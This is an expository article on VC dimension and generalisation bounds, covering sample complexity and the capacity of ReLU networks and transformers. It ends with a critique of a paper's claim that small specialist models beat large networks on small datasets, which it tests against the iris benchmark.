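# Sample needs of large deep networks and small specialist models, and the limits of VC generalisation bounds

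## Test error, capacity and the number of training examples

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well a rule fitted to a finite set of examples will predict new cases of the same kind, and how many examples that takes. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid much of its foundation around 1970. They related the number of examples a learning method needs to its capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns of answers it can fit. Logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, has little capacity. A deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of adjustable weights, has a great deal, so according to the theory it should need far more data. Yet large networks often predict well after training on fewer examples than they have weights. Whether this contradicts the theory depends on what its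 theorems guarantee.

### Training error and test error

An example is an input, such as a medical image, paired with a label, which here takes one of two values, such as "normal" or "abnormal". The learner receives n examples drawn independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A rule assigns a label to every possible input. Its training error is the share of the n examples it mislabels, and its test error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

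A guarantee can hold for every source of data at once because inputs too rare to show up in the sample will also be rare in future cases, so mistakes on them add almost nothing to the expected error. Petersen and Zech (2025) illustrate this in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* with a database of coffees that a taster has scored. If the taster never buys coffee under one euro, the database holds nothing about cheap coffee, but future cases will not include it either. The argument requires the source to stay the same and the draws to be independent. Petersen and Zech admit that draws in real data are typically not independent.

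A learning method chooses its rule from a hypothesis class, the set of all rules it could return. For logistic regression with a threshold, the class contains every way of dividing the input space with a flat boundary. For a network, it contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. Empirical risk minimisation returns the rule in the class with the lowest training error.

The chosen rule can fall short for two reasons, and its test error splits accordingly:

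test error = lowest error any rule could reach + approximation error + estimation error

The lowest achievable error may be above zero, because identical inputs can have different labels. Approximation error is the difference between this minimum and the error of the best rule in the class. Estimation error is the additional error from having to choose a rule using only n examples. Enlarging the class cannot raise the approximation error and may lower it, but it can raise the estimation error because the learner has more rules to choose from.

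Suppose that training and test error differ by at most γ for every rule in the class. The chosen rule's test error is then at most its training error plus γ. Its training error is no higher than the best rule's, since the learner minimised it, and the best rule's training error is at most its own test error plus γ. The estimation error, which is the gap in test error between the chosen rule and the best one, is therefore at most 2γ. Uniform convergence means that γ is small for the whole class at once, and the rest of the theory is largely about how many examples this requires.

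### From one rule to infinitely many

The gap between training and test error is easy to bound for a single rule fixed before anyone looks at the data. The rule gets each example wrong independently, with probability equal to its test error, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two errors differ by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, they are within 4.3 percentage points of each other at 95% confidence.

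The learner breaks this condition by choosing a rule after seeing the sample. Among many rules, a few will do well on the sample by luck. For a class of M rules, a crude bound on the chance that any of them misleads is the sum of the M individual bounds, 2M·e^(−2nε²). With a million rules and the same 1,000 examples, the margin grows only from 4.3 to 9.4 points, because it depends on M through log M. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets log M as the length of the description needed to pick one rule out of the class.

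But a class with real-valued weights contains infinitely many rules, so log M is infinite. We can instead count the different ways its rules label a given set of n inputs. Two rules that assign the same labels to those inputs count as one, so the count is at most 2ⁿ, however many rules the class contains.

### Shattering and VC dimension

A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, the class contains a rule that produces those labels. The VC dimension of the class, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

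A straight line in the plane can classify points by giving each side a different label. Lines can split any three points that are not on a single line in all eight ways, so d is at least 3. No set of four points can be split in every way. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If three or more of the points lie on one line, no line can split them when their labels alternate. So d is exactly 3. In general, linear classifiers on k inputs have VC dimension k + 1, so logistic regression on 20 inputs has d = 21.

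A VC dimension of at least d requires only that some set of d points can be shattered. Lines in the plane cannot shatter three points in a row, but this does not lower their VC dimension, because they can shatter three points that form a triangle.

The VC dimension d of a linear classifier equals its number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true of all classifiers. The rule "label x by the sign of sin(ax)" has a single parameter a, yet its VC dimension is infinite, because when a is large enough, the wave oscillates fast enough to match any labelling of suitably placed points. The relation between d and the number of weights in a network therefore has to be worked out separately.

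### How a finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence

The growth function G(n) is the largest number of distinct labellings that the class can produce on any n points. As long as n is no larger than d, it equals 2ⁿ. The Sauer–Shelah lemma describes what happens beyond that point:

G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n > d

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. Growth that was exponential becomes polynomial. Lines in the plane produce at most 176 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and at most 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ labellings of a hundred.

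The lemma follows from the fact that a collection of labellings shatters at least as many subsets of the points as it has members, counting the empty subset. If the class shatters no set of more than d points, the number of labellings is therefore at most the number of subsets of size d or less, which is the sum above. We prove this fact by induction on the number of labellings. We choose a point on which the labellings disagree and split the collection in two by the label there. By induction, each half shatters at least as many subsets as it has members, and none of these subsets contains the chosen point. If both halves shatter the same subset, the whole collection shatters that subset both with and without the chosen point, so it shatters at least as many subsets as the two counts added together.

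Uniform convergence takes a few more steps, which Zhao sets out as follows.

1. Imagine a second, "ghost" sample of n examples from the same source. Test error is an average over infinitely many possible inputs, which makes it awkward to handle. Error on the ghost sample is a good stand-in for it, and it involves only n inputs.
2. Pool the two samples. On these 2n points the class produces at most G(2n) labellings, so an infinite class has become a finite list.
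3. For each pair of examples, one from each sample, toss a coin to decide whether they swap places. Swapping changes nothing statistically, because all the examples come from the same source. For one fixed labelling, the chance that the error rates on the two samples then differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2).
4. Add up that chance over the whole list. The total is at most 2·G(2n)·e^(−nε²/2).

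When d is finite, the list grows polynomially with n while the chance of being misled on each item shrinks exponentially, so the sum of these chances becomes small once n is large enough. When d is infinite, the list can have 4ⁿ items, and the sum never becomes small.

Petersen and Zech give a version with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a test error no higher than its training error plus

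√(2d·log(en/d)/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

The probability here refers to the drawing of the sample. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that such a guarantee, made before sampling, does not by itself entail that a particular rule with low training error probably has low test error. That conclusion requires a further step of statistical reasoning, much as interpreting a particular confidence interval does.

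### How many examples are enough

Solving the bound for the number of examples gives the sample complexity, which is how many examples are enough to bring the error down to a target ε with confidence 1 − δ. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standard settings. In the agnostic setting, the labels need not match any rule in the class, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best rule's error. In the realizable setting, some rule in the class labels every input correctly.

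| Setting | Examples needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Agnostic: no rule in the class need be perfect | (d + log 1/δ)/ε² |
| Realizable: some rule in the class is perfect | (d + log 1/δ)/ε |

Zou (2026) recounts in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* that both rates are optimal. Michel Talagrand's 1994 result removes the logarithm from the bound above, so plain empirical risk minimisation reaches the optimal rate in the agnostic setting.

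When no rule is perfect, the learner has to compare error rates, and the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε². Telling a rule with 30% error from one with 35% means measuring both error rates to within a few percentage points, and the precision of a measured rate improves only with the square root of the number of examples, n. When a perfect rule exists, the learner can discard any rule that makes a single mistake. A rule with test error ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most e^(−εn), so a small multiple of 1/ε examples is enough to rule it out with high probability. At ε = 5%, 1/ε is 20 and 1/ε² is 400.

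The slower rate can also occur without label noise. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2014 result that, for every d, there is a class that needs on the order of d/ε² examples when each input has one fixed, correct label but no function in the class labels every input correctly.

Between the two settings the rate changes smoothly. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, built a learner whose estimation error is, up to a constant,

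√(L\*(d + log 1/δ)/n) + (d + log 1/δ)/n

where L\* is the test error of the best rule in the class. At L\* = 0 the square root vanishes and the faster rate remains. Once L\* is well above (d + log 1/δ)/n, the square root dominates. For d = 21, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the changeover comes at a best-in-class error of about a quarter of one percent, so on most practical problems the slower rate applies.

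In the realizable setting, the last logarithm took longer to remove. The classic bound, which covers any method that fits the training data perfectly, has d·log(1/ε) in place of d. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2015) removed the logarithm with a majority vote over many rules, each trained on a different part of the data. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) showed that three rules are enough. Without a vote, some rules that fit the data perfectly do not achieve this improved bound.

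Knowing the requirement only up to a constant leaves a wide range of possible sample sizes. For d = 21, a target error ε of 5% and 99% confidence, the lower bounds that Hanneke collects require at least 88 examples in the worst case. The classic upper bound, in the explicit form that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy use, guarantees success from about 19,000 examples. Their own theorem has a better rate, but its constant is ten million, so it guarantees success only from about five billion. The theorems establish how the requirement scales with d and ε, but not how many examples to collect.

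### Lower bounds and the worst source

The lower bounds hold for the worst source of data. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives an example of such a source for the realizable setting. The source produces d + 1 points that the class shatters. One point has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. Every labelling of the d rare points is possible because the class shatters them, so the learner can't infer the label of one from the labels of the others. On rare points missing from the sample, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. To get the error down to ε, it must have seen about half of the rare points. Only a fraction 4ε of the examples are rare points, so this takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε.

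For the agnostic setting, Petersen and Zech state that for every learning method that picks from the class, and every n, some source makes the estimation error exceed √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64. The source can depend on both the method and n. The theorem therefore rules out a method that does well on every source with few examples. It does not establish how well a given method does on photographs or medical records, where the label of one input usually helps predict the labels of similar ones.

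### Vacuous bounds

An upper bound on test error is vacuous if every model satisfies it, as with an error of at most 140%. Petersen and Zech's explicit bound can easily be vacuous. The table gives the margin this bound adds to the training error, in percentage points, at 95% confidence.

| Training examples | d = 21 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19 | 143 |
| 100,000 | 6.7 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 | 34 |

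Even with zero training error, the bound drops below 100% only when there are more than about five examples per unit of VC dimension. It takes about 37 examples per unit to bring the bound below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss on two equally common labels.

A vacuous bound holds both for a model that predicts perfectly and for one that guesses, so it is no evidence that the test error is high. With d = 10,000 and 10,000 examples, the upper bound allows a gap of 143 percentage points between training and test error. The agnostic lower bound forces an estimation error of only 5.6 points, on a data distribution constructed to make learning hard, and with a probability that may be as low as 1 in 64.

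## How large the VC dimension of a neural network is

The d in a VC bound is a property of a network's architecture before any training. The architecture specifies the layers, the units in each layer and the connections between them, but not the weights. Two networks with the same architecture therefore have the same d, even if one was trained on photographs and the other on noise.

For a deep network, we have only upper and lower bounds on d, which depend on the number of weights, W, and the number of layers, L. There is no simple formula like the one for a linear classifier.

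### Counting the labellings of a ReLU network

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W·L·log W. They fixed n inputs, treated the weights as variables, and counted how many labellings the network could produce.

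In the first layer, each unit's weighted sum on a given input is a linear function of the weights, and its sign determines whether the unit is on or off. The signs of these sums, over all units and all n inputs, divide the space of weight settings into regions. Within a region, each first-layer unit stays on or off for each input, so its output is a fixed polynomial in the weights. The second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, which gives polynomials of degree two, and their signs divide each region into smaller ones. Later layers divide the regions further in the same way. In the final regions, the network's output on each input is a polynomial of degree at most L, and its sign is the label.

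A lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren limits how finely polynomials can cut a space: m polynomials of degree at most D in w variables have at most 2(2emD/w)^w combinations of signs. Layer i, with kᵢ units, contributes n·kᵢ polynomials of degree at most i. They depend on Wᵢ variables, the weights in layers 1 to i. Multiplying over the layers gives

number of labellings ≤ ∏ 2(2e·n·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ)

This is a power of n whose exponent, W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L, is at most W·L. Shattering n inputs requires 2ⁿ labellings, and 2ⁿ is larger than this power once n exceeds a constant multiple of W·L·log W, so the VC dimension is at most that multiple.

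A first-layer weight appears in every Wᵢ, so it counts L times, while a last-layer weight counts once. Bartlett and colleagues replace L with an "effective depth", the exponent divided by W, which is close to 1 when most weights are near the output. In a network of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, d is of order W·log W at any depth. Once the on-off pattern of one layer is fixed, its outputs are constants, so the next layer's sums depend only on that next layer's own weights, and each weight counts once.

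### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that, for given W and L, some ReLU network has a VC dimension of at least order W·L·log(W/L), which nearly matches the upper bound. Unlike the upper bound, which holds for every network of that size, this lower bound holds only for networks arranged to make full use of their weights. The construction in the proof stores labels in the digits of the weights.

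The extreme case of this trick is the rule "label x by the sign of sin(ax)", which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. With inputs at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, setting a = π(1 + 10 + 1,000) = 1,011π makes the first and third labels negative and the second positive. The sine is negative at x = 0.1, where ax = 101.1π, positive at x = 0.01, where ax = 10.11π, and negative at x = 0.001, where ax = 1.011π. Each negative label sets its own digit of a/π to 1. A longer number handles more inputs, so one weight can store any number of labels.

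A ReLU network reads digits more slowly. In the construction, each input is a pair (j, i), and weight j stores the labels of all pairs that begin with j, one label per binary digit. The first layer selects the weight, and later layers extract its digits in blocks until the network can output digit i. To extract a block, the network tests in parallel which of many equal intervals contains the number, then passes on the remainder. A deeper network can extract more blocks from each weight, so depth adds capacity. Bartlett and colleagues show that a network with W weights and L layers can read only about L·log(W/L) digits from each weight. The VC dimension is roughly the number of weights times the number of digits the network can read from each.

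The weight count is therefore only a proxy for d. For a ReLU network, d can exceed the weight count by a factor of about L·log W, and for the sine rule the weight count gives no indication of d.

These theorems also assume weights with unlimited precision. A network with W weights, each stored in b bits, can represent at most 2^(bW) rules. Shattering d inputs requires 2^d rules, so d is at most bW. If its single weight is stored in 32 bits, even the sine rule has a VC dimension of at most 32.

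### Two small networks and an image network

A network with 4 inputs and 3 outputs suits the iris-flower problem in the next section. One such network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Each unit has a weight for every incoming connection plus one constant term, so the layers hold 4·64 + 64 = 320, 64·32 + 32 = 2,080 and 32·3 + 3 = 99 weights, or 2,499 in all. A larger network has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and its layers hold 1,280 + 32,896 + 8,256 + 195 = 42,627 weights.

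The VC dimension is defined for two labels, so the bounds below are for single-output versions, which have slightly fewer weights. The table gives the explicit form of the upper bound from Bartlett and colleagues and the limit that 32-bit weights impose.

| Hidden layers | Weights, 3 outputs | Weights, 1 output | Upper bound on d, exact weights | Upper bound on d, 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
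| 64–32 | 2,499 | 2,433 | about 71,000 | about 78,000 |
| 256–128–64 | 42,627 | 42,497 | about 1,980,000 | about 1,360,000 |

For the larger network, counting bits gives a tighter upper bound than the theorem does. Neither figure is an estimate of d. The lower bound that is easy to prove is far smaller. Along a straight line, 64 first-layer units can put 64 bends in the network's output, which is enough to give 65 points any labels, so the d of the smaller network is between 65 and about 71,000. The formula W·L·log W describes how capacity grows with size, but it is a poor guide to the capacity of a particular network.

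Image networks are much larger relative to their data. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, lists twelve widely used ones trained on 1,281,167 photographs from ImageNet. The smallest has 2.5 million weights, about two per photograph, and the largest has 144 million, about 112 per photograph. ResNet-101 has 45 million, or 35 per photograph. The explicit VC bound of the previous section becomes vacuous once the VC dimension d exceeds about a fifth of the number of examples, here about 256,000. If the VC dimension of ResNet-101 is anywhere near its number of weights, the bound gives no information about its test error.

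Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, reach the same conclusion for deep networks in general. They compare networks of 10⁶ to 10⁹ weights, whose VC dimension is of order W·log W for W weights, with typical data sets of 10⁴ to 10⁶ examples. Their estimate of the VC dimension leaves out the factor for depth, which would widen the mismatch.

### Transformers

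The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, adds attention to the ReLU layers. At each position in a text, an attention layer scores the other positions and draws information from those with high scores. The input length T might therefore affect capacity, even though the number of weights does not depend on it.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension of transformers with hard attention, where each position draws only on the positions with the highest score. The upper bound is of order L·W·log(TW), and the lower bound is of order L·W·log(TW/L). The proof of the upper bound extends the counting argument. The signs of the differences between scores determine which positions score highest, and these differences are again polynomials in the weights. Long inputs add many such comparisons,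 but the bound grows only logarithmically with their number. For a transformer with a billion weights, lengthening the input from a thousand to a million positions raises the upper bound by a quarter.

For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues fill the input with a lookup table that lists every possible string of about log₂ T labels. A weight stores the address of the right string, attention retrieves that string, and each additional layer retrieves another. As in the digit construction, a deeper network can recover more labels from each weight.

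Practical transformers use softmax attention, which weights every position in proportion to the exponential of its score. Warren's lemma applies only to polynomials, so it doesn't cover these exponentials. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used a theorem on equations with exponentials. The logarithm of the theorem's bound grows with the square of the number of exponentials, and attention computes one for each pair of positions, or about T² for T positions. The VC dimension therefore grows at most as T⁴ for a given architecture.

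They also found transformers of fixed size whose VC dimension grows at least in proportion to T. These transformers can compute any function of the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, so they can label T + 1 strings with different numbers of 1s in every possible way. The construction changes the code that marks each position to suit the labelling, whereas Yang and colleagues keep that code fixed. Where the true growth rate lies between T and T⁴ is an open question.

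| Architecture | Order of the VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Threshold units | W·log W |
| ReLU units | at most W·L·log W; for some networks at least W·L·log(W/L) |
| Transformer, hard attention | at most L·W·log(TW); for some at least L·W·log(TW/L) |
| Transformer, softmax attention | at most T⁴ for a fixed architecture; for some at least T |

### What "effective VC dimension" can mean

Because d is so large and uncertain, researchers have looked for a smaller number that reflects how much of its class a training method actually uses. They often call this number the effective VC dimension, but the term covers several different quantities.

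One is the result of a measurement that Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994) proposed in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, describe the procedure:

1. Generate 2n labelled examples and split them into halves A and B.
2. Reverse every label in B.
3. Train the classifier on both halves together.
4. Restore the labels of B, and record the difference between the classifier's error rates on A and on B.
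5. Repeat this many times, average the differences, and do the same for several values of n.
6. Find the value of d whose theoretical curve best fits these averages.

A classifier that fits the combined set labels A correctly and B incorrectly, so training pushes the two error rates as far apart as the class allows. If the class can shatter all 2n inputs, the gap between them reaches 100 percentage points. The theoretical curve stays at 100 points until n reaches d/2, then falls to about 72 points at n = d and 19 points at n = 10d.

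For linear classifiers on p inputs, the procedure recovers the known VC dimension, p + 1, but its theoretical basis is weaker. The curve contains two constants that Vapnik and colleagues set numerically. Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994) point out in *On the Effective VC Dimension* that the procedure also assumes real errors follow a formula of the same shape as the VC bound. They thought this assumption needed serious discussion because the bound greatly overestimates the error. *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* adds that variation in the random samples can make the estimate inaccurate.

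McDonald and colleagues offered a proof that the estimate approaches the true d as the simulation grows. In a dissertation on the method, *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*, Mpoudeu (2017) found a gap in that proof and, after running simulations, doubted the claim itself. Neural networks raise a further problem because the procedure needs training to find the rule with the largest possible difference in error, and gradient-based training may stop well short of it. The estimate then depends on the training method as well as on the class.

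Bottou (2014), in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, uses that dependence deliberately, counting only the rules that training can reach. He randomly split 1,000 images of handwritten digits into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each time he trained LeNet5, an early image network with 60,000 weights, from the same starting weights. The median training error was 7.5% and the median test error was 14%. A bound over every rule in the class must allow for all 2^1,000 ways of being right or wrong on the 1,000 images, and it gives an upper limit of 125% on the median test error.

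Bottou then asked how many of these patterns of mistakes training produces. The bound would match the observed errors exactly only if the count were as low as 62. The real count is far higher. Training on 18,000 splits gave 18,000 different patterns, which implies, with more than 80% confidence, that there are over 10⁸. But the bound depends on the logarithm of the count, so even 10⁸ patterns would give a bound of about 21.5% on the median test error. Many of the patterns are also similar, and by grouping similar ones Bottou obtained bounds within a factor of two of the observed test error. These bounds compare the two halves of a fixed collection of images and do not apply to digits from outside it.

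Pastore and colleagues study the VC entropy, which restricts the inputs instead of the rules. It is the logarithm of the number of labellings the class produces on inputs from the actual source, so in principle it can be much smaller than the worst case. It hardly helps for linear classifiers. Lines in the plane can label ten points in exactly 92 ways, whatever the source of the points, provided no three lie on one line. To get a smaller count, Pastore and colleagues had to require that similar inputs share a label.

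The loosest usage replaces d, the VC dimension, with the number of weights. The capacity of a network class can be many times larger than that number, and the capacity of the part that training reaches may be much smaller, so the number of weights measures neither.

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses "effective dimension" to mean the number of directions that a layer's outputs actually occupy after training, which is a different quantity from the VC dimension. In the paper's experiments, a complexity measure based on the effective dimension fell as networks grew. The VC dimension cannot fall in this way, because adding rules to a class never lowers it.

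### Whether training error limits the VC dimension

Rohlfs proposes a shortcut that would avoid most of these difficulties. A network that makes mistakes on its own training set has failed to fit one labelling of that set, and he argues that its VC dimension must therefore be smaller than the number of examples in the set. LeNet-5 makes some errors when trained on 15,000 digits, which would put its VC dimension below 15,000. Every known ImageNet classifier also makes errors on the 1.28 million training images, which would put its VC dimension below 1.28 million.

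The argument fails because the VC dimension depends on the most favourable set of inputs. Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 although they cannot shatter three points in a row. Similarly, a network that cannot shatter one collection of 15,000 digits may still shatter another set of 15,000 inputs. Proving that d is below 15,000 would require showing that every set of 15,000 inputs has a labelling that no setting of the weights produces.

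A training error also does not show that the class lacks a perfect rule even for that training set, since training may have failed to find it or been steered away from it. All twelve ImageNet networks in the survey were trained with penalties on large weights, units switched off at random and altered copies of the images, each of which can keep a network from fitting its data exactly. In Bottou's experiment, LeNet5 made errors on a training set of 500 digits. The same reasoning would put its VC dimension below 500, but Bottou takes it as clear that the figure exceeds 1,000.

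Fitting a single labelling does not show that a network can shatter the data, either. Some networks fit 50,000 images with random labels perfectly, as a later section describes, but Rohlfs himself notes that shattering would require fitting all 2^50,000 labellings. Training error is evidence about what a particular training run can fit on particular data. That may well be more useful to know than the VC dimension, but it cannot replace d in a VC bound.

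## Comparing a large network with a small specialist under VC bounds

A larger hypothesis class tends to lower approximation error and raise estimation error, so whether the large network or the small specialist predicts better should depend on the number of training examples. VC bounds seem to give a way to calculate the number at which one overtakes the other.

### Where the bounds cross

Let the specialist's class have VC dimension d and approximation error ε. Let the network's class have a much larger VC dimension, D, and no approximation error. To compare them, we drop the constants, logarithms and confidence terms from the agnostic bounds and, more drastically, treat each bound as if it were the error. With n training examples, the errors above the lowest achievable error are then

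specialist: ε + √(d/n)

network: √(D/n)

The network is worse when √(D/n) is larger than ε + √(d/n). Multiplying both sides by √n and solving for n gives

n < ((√D − √d)/ε)²

A linear classifier on four inputs has d = 5. For the network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, we take D = 2,500, roughly its number of weights. If the best linear rule is 5 percentage points worse than the best possible rule, the formulas give the network a higher error than the specialist until n reaches (47.8/0.05)², or about 913,000 examples. At that size both errors are 5.2%. Nearly all of the specialist's error is approximation error, which more data cannot reduce, while all of the network's is estimation error.

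If ε is zero, the curves never cross. The network's formula gives an error √500, or about 22, times the specialist's at every n, although both errors shrink towards zero and the difference eventually becomes negligible. In this model, a network overtakes a specialist only if the specialist's class lacks a good enough rule.

The crossing point is very sensitive to both inputs. For this network, the provable range for D runs from 65 to about 71,000.

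| Approximation error of the specialist | D = 65 | D = 2,500 | D = 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 339,000 | 22.8 million | 698 million |
| 5% | 13,600 | 913,000 | 27.9 million |
| 20% | 850 | 57,000 | 1.7 million |

The crossing point also depends on the dropped constants. If both square roots carry a constant c, the crossing point grows by a factor of c². *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) builds its VC bound on the term 72√(d/n), and with c = 72 the crossing point moves from 913,000 to 4.7 billion examples.

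A sharper theorem, the optimal rate of Mathiasen and colleagues, moves the crossing point the other way. In this rate, estimation error depends on the test error of the best rule in the class. If the labels contain no noise, the network's best rule makes no mistakes, so its estimation error is D/n instead of √(D/n). The specialist's is √(εd/n) + d/n. With constants dropped again, the curves cross at about 48,000 examples, close to D/ε. The rate is guaranteed only for a specially built learner that may return a rule from outside the class, not for ordinary training. The theorem also has a constant of 200 million. With that constant included, the network's bound falls below 100% only after about 500 billion examples.

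### The Soft Learning theorem

*Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem based on this kind of comparison. Its method trains a library of K models, 15 of them for classification, and takes a weighted average of their predictions. To set the weights, it collects each model's predictions on examples held out from that model's training, then finds the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that minimise the squared error of the averaged predictions.

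Suppose one model in the library has VC dimension d and an approximation error of at most ε. According to the theorem, the combination's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most ε plus terms of order √(d/n) and (log K)/n. The theorem also states that a deep network with a much larger effective VC dimension D has an error of about √(D/n), which is worse when n is below D/d.

The proof bounds only the error of the combination. The method does nearly as well as the best weighting, which is no worse than putting all the weight on the specialist, and a VC bound limits the specialist's error. Showing that the network's own error is about √(D/n) would require a lower bound for that network on that source of data, but the lemma behind the theorem gives only an upper bound.

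Even for the combination, the proof leaves out the error from choosing the weights, which matters on small datasets. It drops this error because it tends to zero, but the error shrinks like √(K·log n/n), more slowly than the √(d/n) term that the theorem keeps. With 15 models, 104 examples and a loss of at most 1, the formula allows the combination to have nearly four times the specialist's error.

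The threshold D/d is the ratio of the two models' sample requirements, but the theorem uses it as a number of examples. Under the formulas, the specialist needs d/η² examples to bring estimation error down to η and the network needs D/η², so the ratio is D/d for every η. With D = 2,500 and d = 5, the network needs 500 times as many examples. For an estimation error of 10 percentage points, that means 250,000 examples for the network and 500 for the specialist.

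At n = 500 and ε = 5%, the formulas give 15% for the specialist and 224% for the network, so they are nowhere near crossing. The curves would cross there only if the specialist had an approximation error of 214%. By these formulas, the network is worse below 500 examples, but it is also worse at 5,000 and 50,000. For any D and d, the network's formula equals √d at n = D/d, and √d is never below 100%.

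The theorem also drops a logarithm from its lemma, which gives an estimation error of order √(D·log(n/D)/n). For n = 104 and D = 2,500, log(n/D) is −3.2, so the lemma's formula takes the square root of a negative number. The logarithm comes from the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which gives a useful limit only when n exceeds the VC dimension. Because D/d is never larger than D, the estimation-error lemma does not apply anywhere in the theorem's range.

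### The iris example

Aledhari and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the Iris dataset, which its UCI Machine Learning Repository page describes as "an exceedingly simple domain". The dataset has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. A flat boundary separates one species from the other two, but no flat boundary separates those two from each other.

In the example, n = 104 gives an estimation error of √(5/104) = 0.22 for the specialist and √(2,500/104) = 4.9 for the network. The example's conclusion is that the network has too few examples to converge. But 4.9 is an error rate of 490%, and an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous and is no evidence that the network will do badly.

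The specialist's 22% looks informative only because it omits the constants. The explicit bound from Petersen and Zech adds 74 percentage points to the training error at 95% confidence, and 72√(d/n) is about 1,580 points. The value d = 5 also applies only to classification with two labels. *Fantastic Generalization Measures* extends its bound to k labels by multiplying the VC dimension by k². For three species, this raises 22% to 66%, about the error rate of random guessing.

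The figure of 2,500 is also not an established VC dimension for the network. A table in *Soft Learning* gives the VC dimension as of order W·log W, where W is the number of weights, but lists the value of W, 2,500. W·log W would be nearly 20,000, and the theorems on ReLU networks add a factor for depth.

### What happened on the paper's own datasets

Aledhari and colleagues compared ten methods on 37 datasets, 28 of them synthetic. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains each method five times, each time on four fifths of the data, and tests it on the remaining fifth. Two of the methods are plain networks, one with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and the other with layers of 256, 128 and 64. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

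| Dataset | Examples | Logistic regression | 64–32 network | 256–128–64 network | Soft Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 95.3 | 62.7 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| Very small synthetic set | 100 | 81.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Concentric circles | 3,000 | 47.8 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| Quadratic boundary | 5,000 | 49.0 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 97.8 |
| Rotated XOR pattern | 3,000 | 50.9 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.5 |

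On iris, the larger network mislabelled 10 of the 150 flowers, against 56 for the small network and 7 for logistic regression. The small network's result seems to confirm the theorem when taken alone, but the larger network has 17 times as many weights, so VC reasoning predicts that it should do even worse. The larger network also did better on the 100-example dataset, where it got one more example wrong than logistic regression. The small network was barely better than chance there, on two equally common labels.

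Too little training would explain this better than too much capacity. Both networks used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the weights in many small steps. The documentation for scikit-learn's *MLPClassifier*, which implements both networks, recommends Adam for datasets with thousands of examples or more, but notes that another solver, L-BFGS, can converge faster and perform better on small ones. Logistic regression used L-BFGS, with up to 1,000 iterations.

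Early stopping also held out 15% of the networks' training data, which left 102 flowers for fitting and 18 for deciding when to stop. Each pass over the data makes only four small updates with the batch size of 32 listed for the 64–32 architecture. Training ends once ten passes bring no improvement on the 18 flowers, where a single flower changes accuracy by 5.6 points. Training could easily stop before the network has learned much. The larger network gets only one update per pass. But Adam moves every weight by a similar amount at each update, so a network with more weights can probably change its predictions faster.

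The scores also suggest that the small network was under-trained rather than overfitted. A network that recognised the separable species and gave all other flowers one label would score 66.7% on iris, and the small network did worse than that. Another method in the benchmark feeds the outputs of a decision tree, along with the original measurements, into a 64–32 network. A random forest, which averages many such trees, scored 95.3% on iris, so the tree's outputs should be almost enough to identify the species, yet the hybrid scored only 72.0%. Training accuracy would distinguish the two explanations, since an overfitted network does well on its training set and an under-trained one does not, but the benchmark tables give only test accuracy.

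Approximation error explains the last three rows. No straight line separates an inner circle from an outer one, and logistic regression does no better there than guessing. More data would not help, because no linear classifier performs well on this problem.

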